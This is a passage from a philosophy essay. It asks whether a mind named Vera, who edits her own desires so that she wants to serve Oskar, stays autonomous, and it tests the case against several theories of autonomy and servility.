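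Deleting the belief that she matters as much as Oskar has less predictable effects. Vera might come to think her interests count for less than his but still consider herself able to explain and defend what she does. She would then keep the kind of self-worth that Benson requires, and Westlund would have no new objection. On Stoljar's account, her autonomy depends on whether she can still find out that her new belief is false. If she kept her power to question, a good argument might restore the belief she deleted. Superson would have the clearest objection, since Vera no longer appreciates her equal worth.

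For Christman, Vera must still be able to affirm the kind of person she is. He thinks people do this with the help of publicly available ideas. Emily Dickinson didn't need anyone to tell her that she was a wonderful poet, but she could judge her way of life by the idea of a successful poet. Vera can draw on old ideas too, such as the faithful servant or the disciple. If she can see herself as good at such a role and think her own point of view worth having, she may pass his test even though she ranks herself below Oskar.

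This version of the case is awkward for any theory that traces servility to a false belief. On Charles's theory, as Garnett describes it, false beliefs undermine autonomy when they lead to subordination. But when Vera decided to serve Oskar, she knew that she was his equal. She installed the false belief afterwards, perhaps to make the service feel more natural, so it cannot explain her decision, though it may help to keep her in service.

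Giving Oskar control of her money and her home does not change how Vera thinks or feels, so most of the other tests give the same result as before. On Oshana's account, however, it means that Vera is not autonomous. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Oshana holds that reflective and competent people can undermine their own autonomy by deliberately putting themselves in a situation that removes their practical control. She compares such people to feudal serfs, whose lords controlled the ordinary business of their lives. Oshana describes an autonomous person as directing her affairs within a framework of rules that she has set for herself. Vera could reply that she set her rules more deliberately than anyone, but having set them does not give her the power to direct her affairs now.

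One of Christman's examples shows that a person can have purposes of her own with very little power to pursue them. Charity Bowery, who was enslaved in North Carolina, wanted to buy freedom for some of her children and planned to save the money. Her mistress refused to let her have them and sold them one after another. Christman thinks that enslaved people who held on to their own values and sense of themselves kept a minimal autonomy, though he does not call them fully autonomous. Vera, in the mildest version of her case, has all the legal and practical power that Bowery lacked but has given up nearly every purpose of her own. It would be strange to say simply that only one of them governs herself.

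### Without an oppressor

Critics of the Deferential Wife can say that a sexist society taught her to serve. They can say the same of the Angel in the House, a figure from a Coventry Patmore poem that Virginia Woolf mocked. If there was chicken, the Angel took the leg, and if there was a draught, she sat in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that such deference is gendered, because women who are expected to be servile may come to prefer servility. Vera faced no such expectation. In her chapter in Veltman and Piper's volume, Stoljar follows theorists who understand oppression as systematic harm to groups through institutions or social practices. Vera does not serve Oskar as a member of any such group, so there seems to be no oppression for her to have internalised.

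There may be no false norm either. Vera thought that undivided devotion would be the best life for her in particular, not that women, or minds like hers, exist to serve. She may have been wrong, but people are often wrong about which career or marriage will suit them, and we do not conclude that they chose under someone else's rule. If she lacks autonomy, the explanation must be what she now wants, the capacities she has given up, or the power Oskar has over her.

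In the mildest version, Vera has kept her capacities and Oskar has no power over her, so only the content of her desires could impair her autonomy. Bales thinks that content can be enough to impair it. He says in a footnote that servility impairs autonomy even without internalised oppression, and that he would judge a father who was extremely servile towards his children in much the same way. He also suggests that making a servant happy about its servitude may be a further harm, because happiness is an unfitting response to a loss of autonomy. But Vera's happiness is unfitting only if she has lost her autonomy, so we can't use this suggestion to show that she has.

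Another mind, Nora, edits herself to want only to finish a history of polar exploration. She is as single-minded as Vera, has deleted as many other interests, and is just as content. According to Bales, Chomanski thinks the trouble with the Deferential Wife is her obsessiveness, not her servility. If that is right, Nora and Vera should have lost about the same amount of autonomy. Bales disagrees about the wife, and would presumably think Vera had lost something that Nora had kept.

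Nora and Vera do seem to differ. Nora still has to decide which expeditions matter and whether an explorer's diary is reliable, and if she changes her plan for the book, she will do so for her own reasons. But if Oskar takes up sailing on a whim, Vera wants to sail. Garnett calls this practical deference.

But suppose a third mind edits herself to want to do whatever a die roll determines each morning. She does not defer to anyone, yet she doesn't seem to govern herself much better than Vera does. Both have stopped using their own judgement to decide what is worth doing. Being under another person's direction may be an additional loss, and a more dangerous one, because a person, unlike a die, can exploit Vera.

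This loss is a matter of degree. In the mildest version, Vera still has to work out how to give Oskar what he wants, and she can always ask whether she should go on serving him. She has stopped governing most of her days but still controls the arrangement. If she also removes her ability to question it, she loses that control. Removing that ability therefore seems a greater loss to her than the original decision to serve, although an observer might not see any change in what she does.

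### From the choice to the life

If Vera's choice was autonomous, the life she chose may seem autonomous too. We usually think that people who carry out their own decisions are governing themselves, even if they made those decisions long ago. For example, an alcoholic who takes a treatment that permanently removes his craving cannot bring it back, but his sobriety is still his own, and it would be perverse to tell him that he was freer when he might have relapsed. Vera can say that she too used her freedom to become the person she wanted to be.

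Mele's account of compulsion, which Bales uses against the makers of willing servants, gives this argument some support. Bales notes that the dean who hypnotised Beth wronged her partly by bypassing her capacities for control over her own mental life. As Bales reads Mele, a desire that someone develops later and cannot shed is legitimate if it results from those capacities. Vera used hers when she made the edit. So her desire to serve Oskar may be legitimate even if she can never lose it, whereas the same desire would not be legitimate in a servant manufactured with a mind exactly like hers.

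Vera also seems to pass the test that Bales prefers, which concerns disrespect from outside, because the influence came from her. But he allows that impairing autonomy can include failing in a duty to oneself, so he could say that Vera disrespected her own agency. This would criticize how she treated herself, much as Hill criticizes servility, but it would not obviously show that someone else had imposed the desire on her.

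However, someone can have acquired a desire legitimately and still not be governing herself now. The alcoholic's treatment removed one craving and left him free to run the rest of his life, including deciding whether the treatment had been worth it. An edit that made Vera serve Oskar permanently and without question would leave her nothing important to decide. If Oskar later turned cruel, or asked for something that would have horrified her before the edit, she could only carry out a decision she had made without knowing what he would ask for.

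Walsh's examples also suggest that an autonomous choice does not automatically make what follows autonomous. Her nursing student might instead have drifted into the subject and only later come to understand and embrace the work. A woman whose family forced her into an arranged marriage may now treasure her husband and choose to stay with him, but refuse to arrange a marriage for her daughter. In both cases, something that began with little autonomy has become autonomous. If autonomy can develop later without being there at the start, it is hard to see why an autonomous start should guarantee that it lasts.

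These arguments are partly about different things. Mele's account, as Bales reads it, helps explain why Vera's wish to serve is her own and not imposed on her by another person. Walsh's condition, that a person can still see that she might do otherwise, concerns whether Vera can still decide. The permanent, unquestioning Vera could meet the first standard and fail the second, because she would have a desire of her own that she no longer controlled. Metz would presumably still hold her responsible for having made the edit.

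The timing of the edit also matters if we are judging Vera's life as a whole. Walsh points out that a globally autonomous life can include many choices that are not autonomous. If Vera made the permanent edit at eighty, after writing six books, we might reasonably say she had led an autonomous life with an unusual ending. If she made it at twenty, she would have made one autonomous choice and then spent sixty years living with the result. Mill's objection to enforcing slavery contracts applies much more strongly to the edit at twenty.

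In the mildest version, the case that autonomy carries over is much stronger. Vera can question the arrangement and end it, so in effect she renews her choice each day she stays. But she now reviews her life with the desires and contentment she gave herself, which make her likely to approve of it. Benson's student raised the same problem for Christman's test, though Vera at least chose her new values. Still, influencing her own later judgement, even on purpose, made it less useful as a check.

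She could check the edit better by making it lapse every five years. Her old desires would return for a month, and she would then decide whether to renew the edit. If she renewed it each time, with her interest in the book restored and a clear memory of what serving Oskar had been like, it would be hard to deny that the life was her own.

She might not renew it. Just before the first lapse, the contented Vera might ask Oskar to cancel the lapse, because she is happy and dreads wanting other things again. A month later, the restored Vera might be appalled that she had ever asked. Both could be sincere, well informed and able to defend their position. Oskar has a reason to refuse the request, since Vera built in the lapse for the time when she would no longer want it. But if that earlier decision binds the contented Vera, it is less clear why a decision to make the edit permanent would not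 have bound her too. Oskar could reply that the lapse gives her back a choice, whereas the permanent edit would have taken one away. This reply seems right, but it relies on the view that keeping the ability to choose matters more than keeping to what one chose, and Vera rejected that view when she first thought of making the edit permanent.
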